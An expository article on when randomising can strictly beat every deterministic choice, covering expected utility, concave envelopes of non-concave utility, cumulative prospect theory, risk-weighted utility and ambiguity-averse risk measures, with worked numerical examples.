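# When randomising beats every deterministic choice: non-concave utility and cumulative prospect theory

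## Lotteries, utility and two ways to randomise

Decision theory is the study of how a person with given aims should choose when results are uncertain. Its standard account, expected utility theory, dates back to Daniel Bernoulli in the eighteenth century, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern formalised it in 1944. Under this theory, a person choosing alone gains nothing by randomising. If one option is better than the rest, the person should take it, and if two options tie for best, choosing either is as good as tossing a coin between them. Randomising can help in games against an opponent, who could exploit a predictable choice, as a goalkeeper can when a striker always kicks to the same side.

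Yet randomising can make a person strictly better off even when there is no opponent. In some problems the benefit comes from how the person values money, and in others from how the person treats probabilities. People use the word "randomising" for both, which causes much confusion.

### Lotteries and expected utility

A lottery, called a prospect in writing on prospect theory, is a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities. A sure payment of $10 is a lottery with a single outcome of probability 1. Levin (2006), in *Choice under Uncertainty*, uses a football match between Stanford and Cal as an example. With one quarterback, the probabilities of a Stanford win, a Cal win and a tie are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. With another, they are 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9. If the coach picks the quarterback by tossing a fair coin, the match becomes a two-stage lottery, and averaging the two lists gives overall probabilities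 of 19/36, 15/36 and 2/36.

The coach is mixing, which means using a random device, independent of everything else in the problem, to choose among options already available. When we treat the result as one lottery with averaged probabilities, we assume that the person cares only about the final chances of each outcome, not about the number of stages or the fun of tossing the coin.

An expected-utility maximiser attaches a number u(x), the utility of x, to each outcome x. The person then ranks lotteries by the average of these numbers, weighting each by its probability:

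U = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Adding a constant to u, or multiplying it by a positive number, does not change any ranking, so a gain of "0.3 units of utility" means little by itself. A more useful measure is the certainty equivalent, the sure sum of money that the person finds exactly as good as the lottery.

In that formula, the function u describes how utility depends on money, and it can curve in any way. The total U is always linear in the probabilities, so the expected utility of a mixture is the average of its components' expected utilities, weighted by the coin's probabilities. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so mixing never helps an expected-utility maximiser.

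### What the curve of u does to a bet

A function is concave if a chord (a straight line between any two points on its graph) never passes above the graph, and convex if a chord never passes below it. If utility is concave in money, each extra dollar adds no more utility than the one before.

Levin illustrates the effect on risk with a lottery that pays 1 or 3 with equal probability, set against a sure 2. The average payment is the same. The expected utility of the lottery is the height of the chord at its midpoint, halfway between u(1) and u(3), while the utility of the sure payment is the height of the graph at 2. Three simple utility functions give three different verdicts:

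| Utility function | Utility of a sure 2 | Expected utility of 1 or 3 | Certainty equivalent of 1 or 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| √x (concave) | 1.414 | 1.366 | 1.866 |
| x (linear) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| x² (convex) | 4 | 5 | 2.236 |

With square-root utility, the person would give up about 0.13 of the average payment to avoid the risk, and with squared utility they would pay about 0.24 to take it. By Jensen's inequality, the expected utility of any lottery is at most the utility of its average outcome if u is concave, and at least that if u is convex. A person is called risk-averse if they never prefer a lottery to getting its average outcome for sure, which is true exactly when their u is concave.

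Moving from a sure 2 to the lottery over 1 and 3 is a fair bet, meaning a gamble over money with zero expected gain. If utility is concave, no fair bet raises expected utility. Some fair bet is attractive if the graph of the utility function dips below one of its chords at any point, which makes the function non-concave. The function need not be convex throughout.

*Friedman's Risky Methodology* (Starmer, 2004) recounts that economists once believed the marginal utility of money always falls. A utility maximiser whose marginal utility always falls would never join a fair game of chance, but people do gamble, so economists concluded that utility maximisation could not explain risky choices. In 1948, Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage instead dropped the assumption about marginal utility. They proposed a utility curve with both concave and convex segments, so the same person can buy insurance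 against one risk and pay to take another.

### A fair bet and a coin toss

A traveller has $50 and needs $100 for the last train home. Tonight, less than $100 is useless and more than $100 is no better than $100, so utility is 0 below $100 and 1 at $100 or more. Keeping the $50 gives a utility of 0. A fair double-or-nothing bet gives $100 half the time, so its expected utility is 1/2. The traveller should bet, because the utility function's chord from $0 to $100 has height 1/2 at $50, where the function is 0.

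Now suppose the fair bet is unavailable, and the traveller can either keep the $50 or swap it for a raffle ticket that pays $100 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. Keeping the $50 has an expected utility of 0, and the raffle ticket has an expected utility of 0.4. Tossing a fair coin to choose between them gives 0.2, and a biased coin that picks the raffle with probability q gives 0.4q, which is largest when q is 1. The traveller should therefore take the raffle ticket without tossing a coin, even though the utility function is as non-concave as before.

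The two ways to randomise differ in which outcomes the traveller can choose directly. In the double-or-nothing bet, the traveller can get a chance of $100 only by also accepting a chance of $0, and without the bet there is no way to reach $100 at all. In the toss between the $50 and the raffle ticket, both are already available, so the traveller can simply take the better one. Once someone offers the fair bet, accepting it is also an ordinary choice, which the traveller can make without tossing a coin. The traveller can't create the bet by tossing their own coin, because someone else has to take the other side.

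A private coin can replace a fair bet in one case, when a limit has to hold only on average. If the traveller may spend $50 a night on average, spending $100 on heads and nothing on tails respects the limit, but spending $100 every night breaks it. As with the fair bet, the traveller cannot have the chance of spending $100 without the risk of spending nothing.

The remaining case is a toss between options that are already available. *Embrace the randomness* (Tse) notes that leaving a decision to chance seems to throw away the valuable right to choose, yet some participants in experiments pay for a coin flip. No change to the shape of u can explain this preference. Tse (2016), a doctoral thesis on prospect theory and stopping decisions, explains why for someone deciding whether to stop or continue a gamble. If probabilities are not distorted, continuing with some probability between 0 and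 1 is worth no more than the better of the two pure actions, for any utility function. Randomising can be strictly better only if the value of a lottery depends nonlinearly on its probabilities.

### Cumulative prospect theory

The best-known valuation of that kind is cumulative prospect theory (CPT), which Tversky and Kahneman (1992) introduced in *Advances in Prospect Theory* to describe how people actually choose. A person who follows CPT judges outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, often current wealth. Utility is S-shaped, concave for gains and convex for losses. It is also steeper for losses, so a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size, which is called loss aversion. The person also passes probabilities through a weighting function, with separate functions for gains and losses. The weighting applies to cumulative probabilities, such as the chance of winning at least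 $20,000, and typically has an inverse-S shape that exaggerates small chances of extreme results. It is separate from what the person believes about the odds, so someone may know that a chance is one in a hundred and still give it more weight.

CPT therefore differs from expected utility with a concave u in its S-shaped utility and its probability weighting, which have different consequences. The S-shape makes utility non-concave, so it can give a reason to take fair bets, such as an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing instead of a sure loss of $500. Only the weighting can give a reason to toss a coin between available options. Phade and Anantharam (2020) note in *Black-Box Strategies and Equilibrium for Games with Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Players* that if the weighting is linear, the CPT value of a lottery is its expected utility.

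Phade and Anantharam also give an example in which mixing helps. Alice can choose a 0.34 chance of $20,000 or a 0.17 chance of $30,000, and each lottery gives nothing otherwise. She can also toss a biased coin that selects the $20,000 lottery with probability 16/17 and the $30,000 lottery with probability 1/17. The mixture gives her $30,000 with probability 0.01, $20,000 with probability 0.32, and nothing with probability 0.67. Her utility function is x to the power 0.8, which is concave, and every outcome is a gain, so the convex part of an S-shaped curve plays no role. The table compares her CPT values with the expected utilities of someone who has the same utility function but weights outcomes by their actual probabilities.

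| Lottery | Expected utility | CPT value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.34 chance of $20,000 | 938.2 | 969.0 |
| 0.17 chance of $30,000 | 648.9 | 932.3 |
| Mixture, 16/17 and 1/17 | 921.2 | 1,039.1 |

(Phade and Anantharam print 1,022.51 for the mixture. That figure comes from entering 0.32 where the chance of winning at least $20,000 is 0.33, and the correction only widens the gap.)

Under expected utility, the value of the mixture lies between the values of its two components, but under CPT it exceeds both. Alice would accept about $5,400 for the better of the two original lotteries and about $5,900 for the mixture, even though the mixture pays $100 less on average. The coin barely reduces her chance of winning something, and it adds a 1% chance of $30,000, which she weights as if it were about 8%. Her case is the reverse of the traveller's, whose utility was non-concave and whose probabilities were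 linear. If the coin picks the $30,000 lottery, Alice would at that moment prefer the $20,000 one, so the mixture is worth its full value only if she is bound to follow the toss.

Non-linear weighting does not guarantee a gain from mixing. In another of Phade and Anantharam's examples, two lotteries each have a CPT value of 2.000 and their even mixture has a value of 1.985, so mixing lowers the value slightly. Mixing can help only where a valuation is not quasi-convex. Henderson, Hobson and Zeng (2017), in *Optimal Stopping and the Sufficiency of Randomized Threshold Strategies*, define a valuation as quasi-convex if no mixture is worth more than the better of its two components. Expected utility always has this property, but CPT in general does not.

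### Deterministic and randomised rules

A deterministic rule fixes one action for each situation the person may meet, so it is one option in a single choice and a complete plan in a gamble over several rounds. Much of the work on CPT and randomising uses a casino model that the economist Nicholas Barberis proposed in 2012, in which a gambler may take up to a set number of even-odds $1 bets and may leave after any of them. A deterministic plan in this model specifies whether to stop or continue for each combination of round and winnings, while a randomised plan specifies a probability of continuing.

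Henderson and colleagues use a different kind of randomised plan, in which the gambler draws a lower and an upper limit at random before starting and plays until the winnings reach one of them. In both kinds of plan, the randomising device must be independent of the bets. Hu, Obłój and Zhou (2021), in *When to Quit Gambling, if You Must!*, represent the device by a random number that the gambler has from the start and that carries no information about the roulette wheel.

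A gambler in the casino can randomise in both ways. Each spin of the wheel is a fair bet, which replaces a sure $0 with an even chance of winning or losing $1. Gamblers mix when they toss their own coin to decide whether to stay for another spin.

A deterministic rule is a randomised rule whose probabilities are all 0 or 1, so the best randomised rule is never worse than the best deterministic one. The stronger claim, that it is strictly better, means that its value exceeds that of every deterministic rule. Beating one particular deterministic rule is not enough, since a coin toss between a good option and a bad one beats the bad one.

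*Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2025) gives a small example. At the only decision point, the agent can take a safe payoff of 2 or a risky one that gives 1 with probability 0.9 and 5 with probability 0.1, for an average of 1.4. Playing safe with probability about 0.7 and risky with probability about 0.3 gives a higher CPT value than either deterministic rule, always safe or always risky. The reason is probably the same as in Alice's case: mixing cuts the chance of the 5 to about 3% at that point, and CPT inflates small chances of the top prize.

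In games of several rounds, "every deterministic rule" has to include rules that use the gambler's memory, because the history of play can replace a coin toss. Suppose a gambler is back at zero after two bets. If he leaves when the win came first and stays when the loss came first, he leaves half the time. *Path-Dependent and Randomized Strategies in Barberis' Casino Gambling Model* shows that any plan based on the betting history is equivalent to a randomisation over plans that ignore it. But Hu and colleagues also explain that a plan based on coin tosses may have no equivalent among deterministic plans that use the history, and that the best CPT value with a coin can be strictly higher than the best with memory alone.

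## Check whether the objective is linear in probability

Whether tossing a coin can help depends on how the value of a mixture relates to the values of the options in it. Suppose two available options are worth A and B, and a coin selects the first with probability t. If the mixture is worth the weighted average of the two, its value is

V(t) = tA + (1 − t)B = B + t(A − B)

and no coin can beat the better option. When A is larger than B, V rises steadily with t and peaks at t = 1, which means taking the first option outright. When B is larger, V peaks at t = 0. When the two tie, V is the same for every t.

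Expected utility is always linear in probability. If an outcome x has probability p(x) under the first option and q(x) under the second, the mixture gives it probability tp(x) + (1 − t)q(x). Multiplying by u(x) and summing over the outcomes gives tA + (1 − t)B. Since u(x) is a fixed number for each outcome, this holds for any shape of u, including a concave u, an S-shaped u and the stranded traveller's.

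The same argument covers any number of options. Let their values be A₁ to Aₙ, let M be the largest of these, and let the random device pick them with probabilities t₁ to tₙ. Then

t₁A₁ + … + tₙAₙ ≤ t₁M + … + tₙM = M

The two sides are equal only if every option with a positive probability is worth M. An expected-utility maximiser will therefore toss a coin only between options that tie for best, and the coin's bias won't matter. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, points out that this fits badly with everyday life, where people go to some trouble to toss a coin and often want a fair one.

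The no-gain result doesn't require linearity. Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, derives it for any value function that is convex in the probabilities, meaning that a mixture is worth at most the weighted average of its components. Quasi-convexity, a weaker condition, is also enough, because it means that a mixture is worth at most as much as its best component.

The objective is linear in probability if it can be written as a sum in which each probability is multiplied by a fixed number. In that case, randomising cannot improve on the best available option. A squared probability, a minimum over several distributions, or a weighting function usually makes the objective non-linear. The next step is then to check whether some mixture beats all its components.

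### Sequences of choices

Suppose a gambler takes a first bet with probability 1/2 and, if he does, takes a second with probability 1/3. He could get the same chances by picking a complete plan at random before he starts: leave at once with probability 1/2, leave after one bet with probability 1/3, or play both bets with probability 1/6. His expected utility is the average over these three deterministic plans, weighted by their probabilities, so the best of them is at least as good as randomising. Icard traces the general result to Kuhn's theorem in game theory, which shows how to replace randomising along the way with a single random choice among deterministic plans.

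The theorem can fail for someone who forgets. Zollman retells an example by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, in which a professor driving home must turn off after the second of two identical barns. Turning there is worth 3, turning after the first barn is worth 0, and never turning is worth 1. At each barn she cannot remember whether she has already passed one, so her only deterministic plans are always to turn, worth 0, and never to turn, worth 1. If she turns with probability p at each barn, her expected utility is

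3p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + p − 2p²

which peaks at 9/8 when p is 1/4. Tossing one coin before leaving, and obeying it at both barns, would only average 0 and 1. Separate tosses give her a chance of going straight at the first barn and turning at the second, which neither deterministic plan allows.

Icard argues that limited memory makes randomising useful in far more cases. In one of his examples, an agent with only two memory states watches a coin and must guess whether it lands heads 99% or 90% of the time. After 500 tosses, every deterministic rule does barely better than chance. A rule that occasionally switches back to the 99% guess at random is right at least 77% of the time.

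### Average limits, worst cases and predictors

The no-gain proof compares a mixture with its better component, so it assumes that the person is free to choose that component outright. A limit on an expected value can rule this out. Suppose a factory earns $10,000 a day and emits 4 tonnes of a pollutant if it runs fast, and earns $4,000 and emits 1 tonne if it runs slowly. Its permit allows expected emissions of 2 tonnes a day. Running fast for certain breaks the limit, and running slowly for certain earns $4,000. Running fast with probability 1/3 meets the limit exactly and raises expected earnings to $6,000, even though expected earnings are linear in the probabilities. If the permit instead limited average emissions over a long period, running fast every third day would earn the same on average without randomising. The factory would have to run slowly every day if the permit capped each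 day's actual emissions at 2 tonnes.

A worst-case criterion breaks linearity in a different way. Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2016), in *“Dice”-sion making under uncertainty*, adapt an urn game associated with Daniel Ellsberg. The urn holds red and blue balls in unknown proportions. A player names a colour and draws a ball, losing $1 if the colours match and winning $1 if they differ. The player judges each choice by its expected payoff under the least favourable proportions. Naming red is then worth −$1, because every ball may be red, and naming blue is worth the same. Naming red with probability p is worth

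−2|p − 1/2|

which rises to $0 at p = 1/2. For any one urn the expected payoff is linear in p, but the minimum of several linear functions can peak between the two ends.

An opponent who predicts the player's strategy has much the same effect. Icard considers rock-paper-scissors against someone who learns the player's probabilities before moving. Any fixed move always loses, while playing all three with equal probability loses only a third of the time. Zollman discusses Death in Damascus, in which an agent must go to Aleppo or Damascus and an oracle sends death to the city it predicts the agent will choose. Tossing a coin whose outcome the oracle cannot predict raises the agent's chance of survival from 0 to 1/2.

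In both cases the odds change with the player's strategy, so A and B do not stay fixed as t varies. If the player has fixed beliefs about the opponent, the theorem applies again. For example, someone who thinks rock slightly more likely than paper or scissors, and those two equally likely, should play paper. Zollman also notes that the coin helps here only because it keeps the other side uncertain, so an agent who could hide a deliberate choice from the oracle would not need it.

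The remaining exception is a valuation that is not linear in probabilities even when these are known and nobody is predicting anything. CPT is one, because of its probability weighting. Another is risk-weighted expected utility, which the philosopher Lara Buchak proposed as a theory of rational choice. Take a lottery with three outcomes, listed from worst to best, whose utilities are u₁, u₂ and u₃ and whose probabilities are p₁, p₂ and p₃. Its value is

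u₁ + (u₂ − u₁) r(p₂ + p₃) + (u₃ − u₂) r(p₃)

The function r weights the chance of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility.

Zollman gives an example with r(p) = √p. Option 1 has a utility of 2 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1. Option 2 has a utility of 10 with probability 0.1 and −2 with probability 0.9. Their risk-weighted values are 1.38 and 1.79, but choosing option 1 with probability 0.517 and option 2 otherwise has a value of 2.42. An expected-utility maximiser would choose option 1 without randomising, since the expected utilities are 0.8 and −0.8.

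### Which risk measures reward randomising

In finance and operations research, people often rank decisions by a risk measure, a number that is lower for a more attractive uncertain payoff. Delage and colleagues study measures that depend only on the payoff's probability distribution. When that distribution is known, they prove that deterministic decisions remain optimal under either of two conditions:

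- Both the risk measure and the set of available decisions are convex.
- The risk measure never rates a mixture as less risky than its less risky component. In terms of value, this is quasi-convexity, and it is enough whatever decisions are available.

The first condition covers an investor who can divide money between two funds. A half-and-half split pays the average of the two funds in every state of the market, while a coin toss pays the full return of one or the other. Under a convex risk measure, the split is never riskier than the toss. But a manager choosing which of two factories to build may be unable to build half of each. Whether randomising can help then depends on the second condition. If a measure violates it, there is some problem in which a coin toss is less risky than every deterministic choice.

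| What the measure uses | Can mixing reduce the risk? |
|---|---|
| Expected utility | No |
| Value-at-risk (a loss threshold at a set probability) | No |
| Conditional value-at-risk (the average loss in a set share of worst cases) | No |
| Mean with variance or standard deviation | No |
| Mean with shortfalls below a fixed target | No |
| Mean with shortfalls below the lottery's own mean | Yes |
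| Mean with absolute deviations from the mean, raised to a power other than 2 | Yes |

Several of the measures under which randomising never helps are non-linear in probability. Under conditional value-at-risk, randomising can even increase the risk. Delage and colleagues compare a sure loss of 1 with a 25% chance of losing 2. The average loss over the worst half of cases is 1 for each option, but 1.25 for a fair coin toss between them.

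Variance and semi-variance, which counts only shortfalls below the mean, differ because the mean minimises the average squared deviation but not the average squared shortfall. Variance is therefore a minimum of functions that are each linear in the probabilities. Tossing a coin to choose between two options cannot bring such a minimum below the lower of their two values, and lower variance is better, so the coin cannot help. (The urn game's objective was also a minimum of linear functions, but higher was better there, which favoured the coin.) This argument does not apply to semi-variance.

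Delage and colleagues illustrate the gain with a manager who must choose one of five projects, each equally likely to have a low or a high value. She measures risk as semi-variance minus the mean. The table shows three of the projects and her best randomised choice, with values and means in millions of dollars.

| Choice | Low and high values | Mean | Semi-variance | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project 1 | 0.45, 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.00 | −0.52 |
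| Project 2 | 0.04, 1.79 | 0.92 | 0.38 | −0.53 |
| Project 4 | −0.10, 5.39 | 2.65 | 3.77 | 1.13 |
| Project 1 with probability 81%, project 4 with 19% | | 0.92 | 0.24 | −0.69 |

Project 2 is the best single choice. The mixture has almost the same mean and a much smaller semi-variance, even though project 4 alone is far too risky for her.

Her measure of risk can rise, however, when only a project's high value increases, because that raises the mean and makes the low value a larger shortfall. Mixing can lower measured risk even without this flaw. If she uses the square root of the semi-variance, with a weight of at most 1, a payoff that is higher in every case never counts as riskier. In another of the paper's examples, two lotteries each have a risk of about 1.00 under that measure, and their even mixture has a risk of 0.99.

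### When the probabilities are unknown

Often a decision-maker knows only that the true distribution belongs to some set. Delage and colleagues call a risk measure ambiguity-averse if, roughly, it assigns lower risk to payoffs whose distributions are less uncertain, and they show that this amounts to judging each decision by the worst distribution in the set. They then prove that, for every such measure satisfying mild technical conditions, there is a problem in which a randomised decision beats all deterministic ones. This includes the worst-case versions of expected value and conditional value-at-risk, even though randomising improves neither when the probabilities are known.

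The proof extends the urn game to K colours in unknown proportions. Whichever colour the player names, every ball may be that colour, so the worst case is a certain loss of $1. If the player picks the colour by rolling a fair K-sided die, the chance of losing is 1/K whatever the urn contains. As K grows, the game becomes almost as good as a sure gain of $1, so for some K rolling the die must be better than the sure loss. The theorem guarantees one such problem for each measure, but randomising need not help in every problem. If the measure is convex and the person can blend decisions, as the investor can, deterministic choices are still optimal.

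The gain from randomising can be large. In the project example, Delage and colleagues let the probabilities of the low and high values shift, but limit the total shift across the five projects. The best single project then guarantees an expected value of $0.50 million, while a mixture of projects 3, 4 and 5 guarantees $1.48 million. The limit prevents the probabilities for all three projects in the mixture from shifting fully to their worst case at once. (The paper names project 5 as the best single choice, but its formula gives project 5 a worst case of −$0.51 million, and the $0.50 million belongs to project 1.)

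The advantage was smaller in a more applied test. *The value of randomized strategies in distributionally robust risk averse network interdiction games* (2020) studies which links of a network to cut to reduce an opponent's flow. The average improvement in worst-case conditional value-at-risk from randomising grew with ambiguity, reaching 4.67%.

### Can a rational agent strictly prefer the coin?

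The no-gain theorem doesn't settle whether a rational agent may value lotteries non-linearly. Zollman is sceptical. An agent who strictly prefers a mixture to one of its components becomes worse off, by her own valuation, when the coin lands on that component. In his example of Buchak's theory, the agent has a mixture worth 2.42. If the coin lands on option 1, worth 1.38, she wishes she had taken option 2, worth 1.79. She would rather not learn how the coin landed, and if she does, she wants to toss again. An expected-utility maximiser never has this regret, because she tosses only between options she values equally.

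*Risk-taking and tie-breaking* (Doody, 2023) raises a problem for agents who dislike mixtures. With r(p) = p², a gamble that pays 4 with probability 1/4 and otherwise 2 is worth 2.125, as is a gamble that pays 3 with probability 3/4 and otherwise 1. An even toss between them has the same mean and variance as each gamble but is worth only 2.03, so the agent may take either gamble but may not toss a coin to choose between them.

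The agent's choices can look even worse than that. Suppose one door leads to a choice among the two gambles and $2.125 in cash, and she expects to pick each prize with equal probability. If her utility equals dollars, she values that door at $2. She therefore prefers a second door that leads only to about $2.06, even though she likes every prize behind the first door better.

*Rational risk-aversion* (2024) rejects expected utility as too restrictive about risk, but defends betweenness, the requirement that a mixture always rank between its components. Under betweenness, an agent who is indifferent between two options values a coin toss between them the same as either one. Her valuation can be non-linear, but she can never gain by mixing.

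The economist Mark Machina gave the best-known reply to the charge of inconsistency. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) quotes his argument and calls it compelling. The charge assumes that once the coin has landed, the agent should consider only what can still happen. Machina objects that this is a version of separability, the assumption that people with non-linear valuations reject. For them, the value of an outcome can depend on what else might have happened.

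In one of Zollman's cases, a parent can attend either a daughter's softball game or a son's concert, and tosses a coin because an equal chance is fairer than favouring one child. Zollman observes that the losing child can then ask for another toss. On Machina's reasoning, the parent can consistently refuse, because the fair chance the child already had still counts.

Others defend non-linear valuations more directly. *Ellsberg's Paradox and the Value of Chances* argues that people may reasonably care more about an increase in a small chance of something good than about an equal increase in a large chance. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) argues that if an agent cares about the pattern of risk for its own sake, her behaviour over a series of choices cannot prove her irrational. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak also maintains that people who follow her theory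 are rational.

*Atsitiktiniai sprendimai kaip racionalūs sprendimai* ("Random decisions as rational decisions") offers a different defence of randomising. It argues that a random choice can be the only rational one in some symmetrical dilemmas because it reduces regret. But if a bad result hurts less after a coin toss, the toss has created a new outcome, so the choice is no longer a mixture of the original options. Zollman makes the same point about people who simply enjoy tossing coins. Expected utility can account for the reduced regret, and the no-gain theorem still holds.

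Machina's reply answers the charge of inconsistency, but it requires the agent to let risks that have already passed affect what she does now. That is easier to accept for the parent than for the manager. If the random draw gives the manager project 1, her risk is −0.52 when project 2 would give −0.53, and nobody has a claim to the chance that has passed. Delage and colleagues accept that some people will, for this reason, reject any criterion that rewards randomising. They add that such criteria are routinely used, and that anyone who relies on one but considers only deterministic decisions may do worse by that criterion.

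## Measure the gain when the utility function is not concave

A fair bet, or a limit that has to hold only on average, can make randomising worthwhile for an expected-utility maximiser. When it does, the concave envelope of the utility function gives the size of the gain and the outcomes to mix.

### The concave envelope

The concave envelope of a utility function u, written û here, is the smallest concave function that lies on or above u. It is like a string pulled tight over the top of the graph, which follows the graph in some places and runs straight across every dip. In *Dynamic Lagrange Multipliers in a Non-concave Utility Framework*, Liu, Schied and Shen (2026) prove that, under mild conditions on u, the envelope is straight wherever it lies strictly above the graph.

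A person with wealth x who can take any fair bet can reach an expected utility of û(x), and no more. To see why they cannot do better, suppose a fair bet leaves them with random wealth X, whose average is x. Then

E[u(X)] ≤ E[û(X)] ≤ û(x)

The first step holds because û is never below u, and the second is Jensen's inequality, since û is concave.

To see how they can reach û(x), suppose x lies under a straight stretch of the envelope that touches the graph at a and b. The person takes a bet that leaves them with b with probability

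p = (x − a) / (b − a)

and with a otherwise. Their average wealth is then x, and their expected utility is the height of the straight line at x, which is û(x). The gain from betting is therefore û(x) − u(x), and a bet with two outcomes is enough to get all of it.

The stranded traveller needs $100, so the envelope rises in a straight line from 0 at $0 to 1 at $100. With $80, the best fair bet is worth 0.8. If the fare were a fraction of a cent above $100, the traveller would aim for that amount. But if any amount above $100 were enough and exactly $100 were not, the value of a fair bet could get as close to 0.8 as we like without reaching it.

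The same reasoning covers unfair bets. If a bet costs the person c on average, its expected utility is at most û(x − c), so it can be attractive only if û(x − c) is above u(x).

### A limit on average spending

Suppose someone chooses how much to spend, may randomise, and must keep average spending at or below m. If spending more never lowers utility, the proof above still applies and the best achievable value is û(m). A private coin is enough for the randomisation in this case.

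For example, a shop has an average advertising budget of £500 a week. Spending x thousand pounds in a week brings in x²/(1 + x²) thousand customers, because small campaigns go unnoticed and large ones run out of people to reach. Spending £500 every week brings in 200 customers a week. Spending £1,000 with probability 1/2 and nothing otherwise brings in 250 on average.

The tangent-line method finds the two amounts to mix. It sets a notional price y on each unit of the shop's budget and finds the spending x that maximises u(x) − yx. On the graph, this means lowering a line of slope y until it touches u. The shop's best choice is to spend nothing if y is above 1/2 and more than £1,000 if y is below 1/2. At exactly 1/2, spending nothing and spending £1,000 tie. No price makes £500 the best choice, so the shop should mix spending nothing with spending £1,000.

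In general:

1. For each price y, find every x that maximises u(x) − yx.
2. If some price makes m a best choice, spend m for certain.
3. Otherwise, find the price at which the best choice jumps across m. The two ends of the jump are a and b.
4. Choose b with probability (m − a)/(b − a), and a otherwise.

If V(y) is the maximum found in the first step at price y, the envelope at x is the smallest value of V(y) + xy over all prices y, which is how Liu and colleagues construct it. The price at the jump is the slope of the straight stretch, so it equals the utility that one more unit of average budget would add.

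### An S-shaped example

Let utility be √x for a gain of x and −2√x for a loss of x, and suppose nobody can lose more than 4. This utility function has the shape CPT uses, but we weight outcomes by their actual probabilities.

Utility is convex over all losses, so the straight part of the envelope must start at the largest loss, −4, where utility is also −4. It touches the graph again at some gain b, where the slope of √x equals the slope of the line:

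1 / (2√b) = (√b + 4) / (b + 4)

This simplifies to b + 8√b − 4 = 0, so √b = √20 − 4, or about 0.472, and b is about 0.223. The line has a slope of about 1.059. *S-shaped Utility Maximization with VaR Constraint and Partial Information* (Zhu, Davey and Zheng, 2025) gives the corresponding equation for general S-shaped utilities, with wealth measured from the lowest possible level.

Staying put is worth −2 to a person who has lost 1. The envelope at −1 is −4 + 3 × 1.059, or about −0.82. A fair bet achieves this value by ending at 0.22 with probability 3/4.223, or about 0.71, and at −4 otherwise. The table compares this bet with some other fair bets.

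| Choice after losing 1 | Chance of the higher outcome | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at −1 | | −2.00 |
| End at 0 or −2 | 0.50 | −1.41 |
| End at 0 or −4 | 0.75 | −1.00 |
| End at 0.22 or −4 | 0.71 | −0.82 |
| End at 1 or −4 | 0.60 | −1.00 |

A sure loss of 0.17 also has a utility of −0.82, so the chance to bet is worth about 0.83 in money to this person. They would even accept a bet that loses 1.11 on average, since a 45% chance of ending at 0.22 and a 55% chance of ending at −4 is as good to them as staying at −1.

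Betting can also help someone who has lost nothing. From 0, a 95% chance of winning 0.22 with a 5% chance of losing 4 has an expected utility of 0.24. A small even-odds bet lowers expected utility because the loss counts double. The lopsided bet raises it because √x is very steep near zero, so even a tiny gain adds a lot of utility.

The S-shape gives the person at −1 a reason to take the best bet, but not to randomise whether to take it. Accepting it with probability t is worth −2 + 1.18t, which is highest at t = 1.

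The value of the best bet depends heavily on the cap on losses. From −1, the best bet would be worth 0.97 if the person could lose up to 100, and 11.78 if they could lose up to 10,000. Without a cap, there is no best bet. *Stochastic Dominance Constrained Optimization with S-shaped Utilities* (2025) explains that an S-shaped utility with no lower bound on wealth has no concave envelope, and shows that a constraint on the whole distribution of final wealth can replace the bound.

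Carassus and Rásonyi (2018), in *Maximization of Non-Concave Utility Functions in Discrete-Time Financial Market Models*, show how easily the problem arises. Suppose a gain of x adds x to the power α to utility, and a loss of x subtracts x to the power β. If α is larger than β, the expected utility of an even-odds bet grows without limit as the stake rises. They prove that a best strategy exists in a market with a finite number of trading dates if α is smaller than β and some further conditions hold. Having α smaller than β would not be enough for someone who could take any fair bet. If β is below 1, that person could accept a tiny probability of a huge loss in exchange for a large, almost certain gain, and the possible loss would barely reduce expected utility.

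Investors and firms often face a softer limit, such as value-at-risk, which restricts the chance of a large loss. Suppose the person at −1 may have at most a 10% chance of losing more than 2. The best bet then has three outcomes: −4 with probability 10%, −2 with probability 33%, and 0.11 with probability 57%. It is worth −1.15, so the limit lowers their utility by 0.33 units. Zhu and colleagues solve such problems by adding a bonus to the utility of every outcome that avoids a large loss, drawing the envelope of the new function, and adjusting the bonus until the chance of a large loss matches the limit. Here the bonus is 1.82, and a single line touches the new graph at all three outcomes.

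### Gambling, insurance and borrowing

Friedman and Savage's 1948 utility curve is concave at low wealth, convex in the middle and concave again at high wealth. Its envelope bridges the middle with a straight line from a to b. If a person's wealth is just above a, the best fair bet resembles a lottery ticket, which will probably lose them a little but might take them to b. The same person will insure against a fire that would leave them far below a, where the curve is concave.

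In a passage that Starmer quotes, Friedman and Savage say only that people "behave as if they calculated and compared expected utilities". They did not suppose that people consult such a curve before buying a ticket. This as-if claim does not explain why the curve should have a convex part.

One reason utility can fail to be concave is that people cannot buy half of some things. Crossley, Low and Smith (2016), in *Do consumers gamble to convexify?*, credit this explanation to a 1965 paper by Ng. Suppose a person has £400 for the year and a holiday costs £300. Their utility is the square root of what they spend on everything else, in hundreds of pounds, plus 1 if they take the holiday. Their utility is 2 with or without the holiday. The best fair bet leaves them with £525 with probability 0.58 and £225 otherwise. They take the holiday only if they win, so they have £225 for everything else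 either way. The bet raises their expected utility to 2.083, as much as a certain extra £17 would raise it. The person is risk-averse about spending on everything else, but the bet only decides whether they go on holiday.

Martin Bailey, Mancur Olson and Paul Wonnacott objected in 1980 that people who can borrow and save have no need to gamble. Instead of tossing a coin, the person could take a holiday in some years and not in others. Suppose the person lives for two years, earns £400 in each, and pays no interest. One holiday leaves £500 to spread over both years, for an average utility of 2.081 a year. Borrowing or saving therefore gives about 97% of the gain from gambling, with no risk.

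Farrell and Hartley (2000), in *Intertemporal Substitution and Gambling for Long-Lived Agents*, confirm the objection for people with an infinite horizon who discount the future at the interest rate. For them, borrowing and lending are at least as good as any fair gamble and strictly better than an unfair one. If their discount rate differs from the interest rate, people may want to gamble, but never in more than one period. Farrell and Hartley conclude that this casts considerable doubt on Friedman and Savage's explanation, since real gamblers gamble repeatedly.

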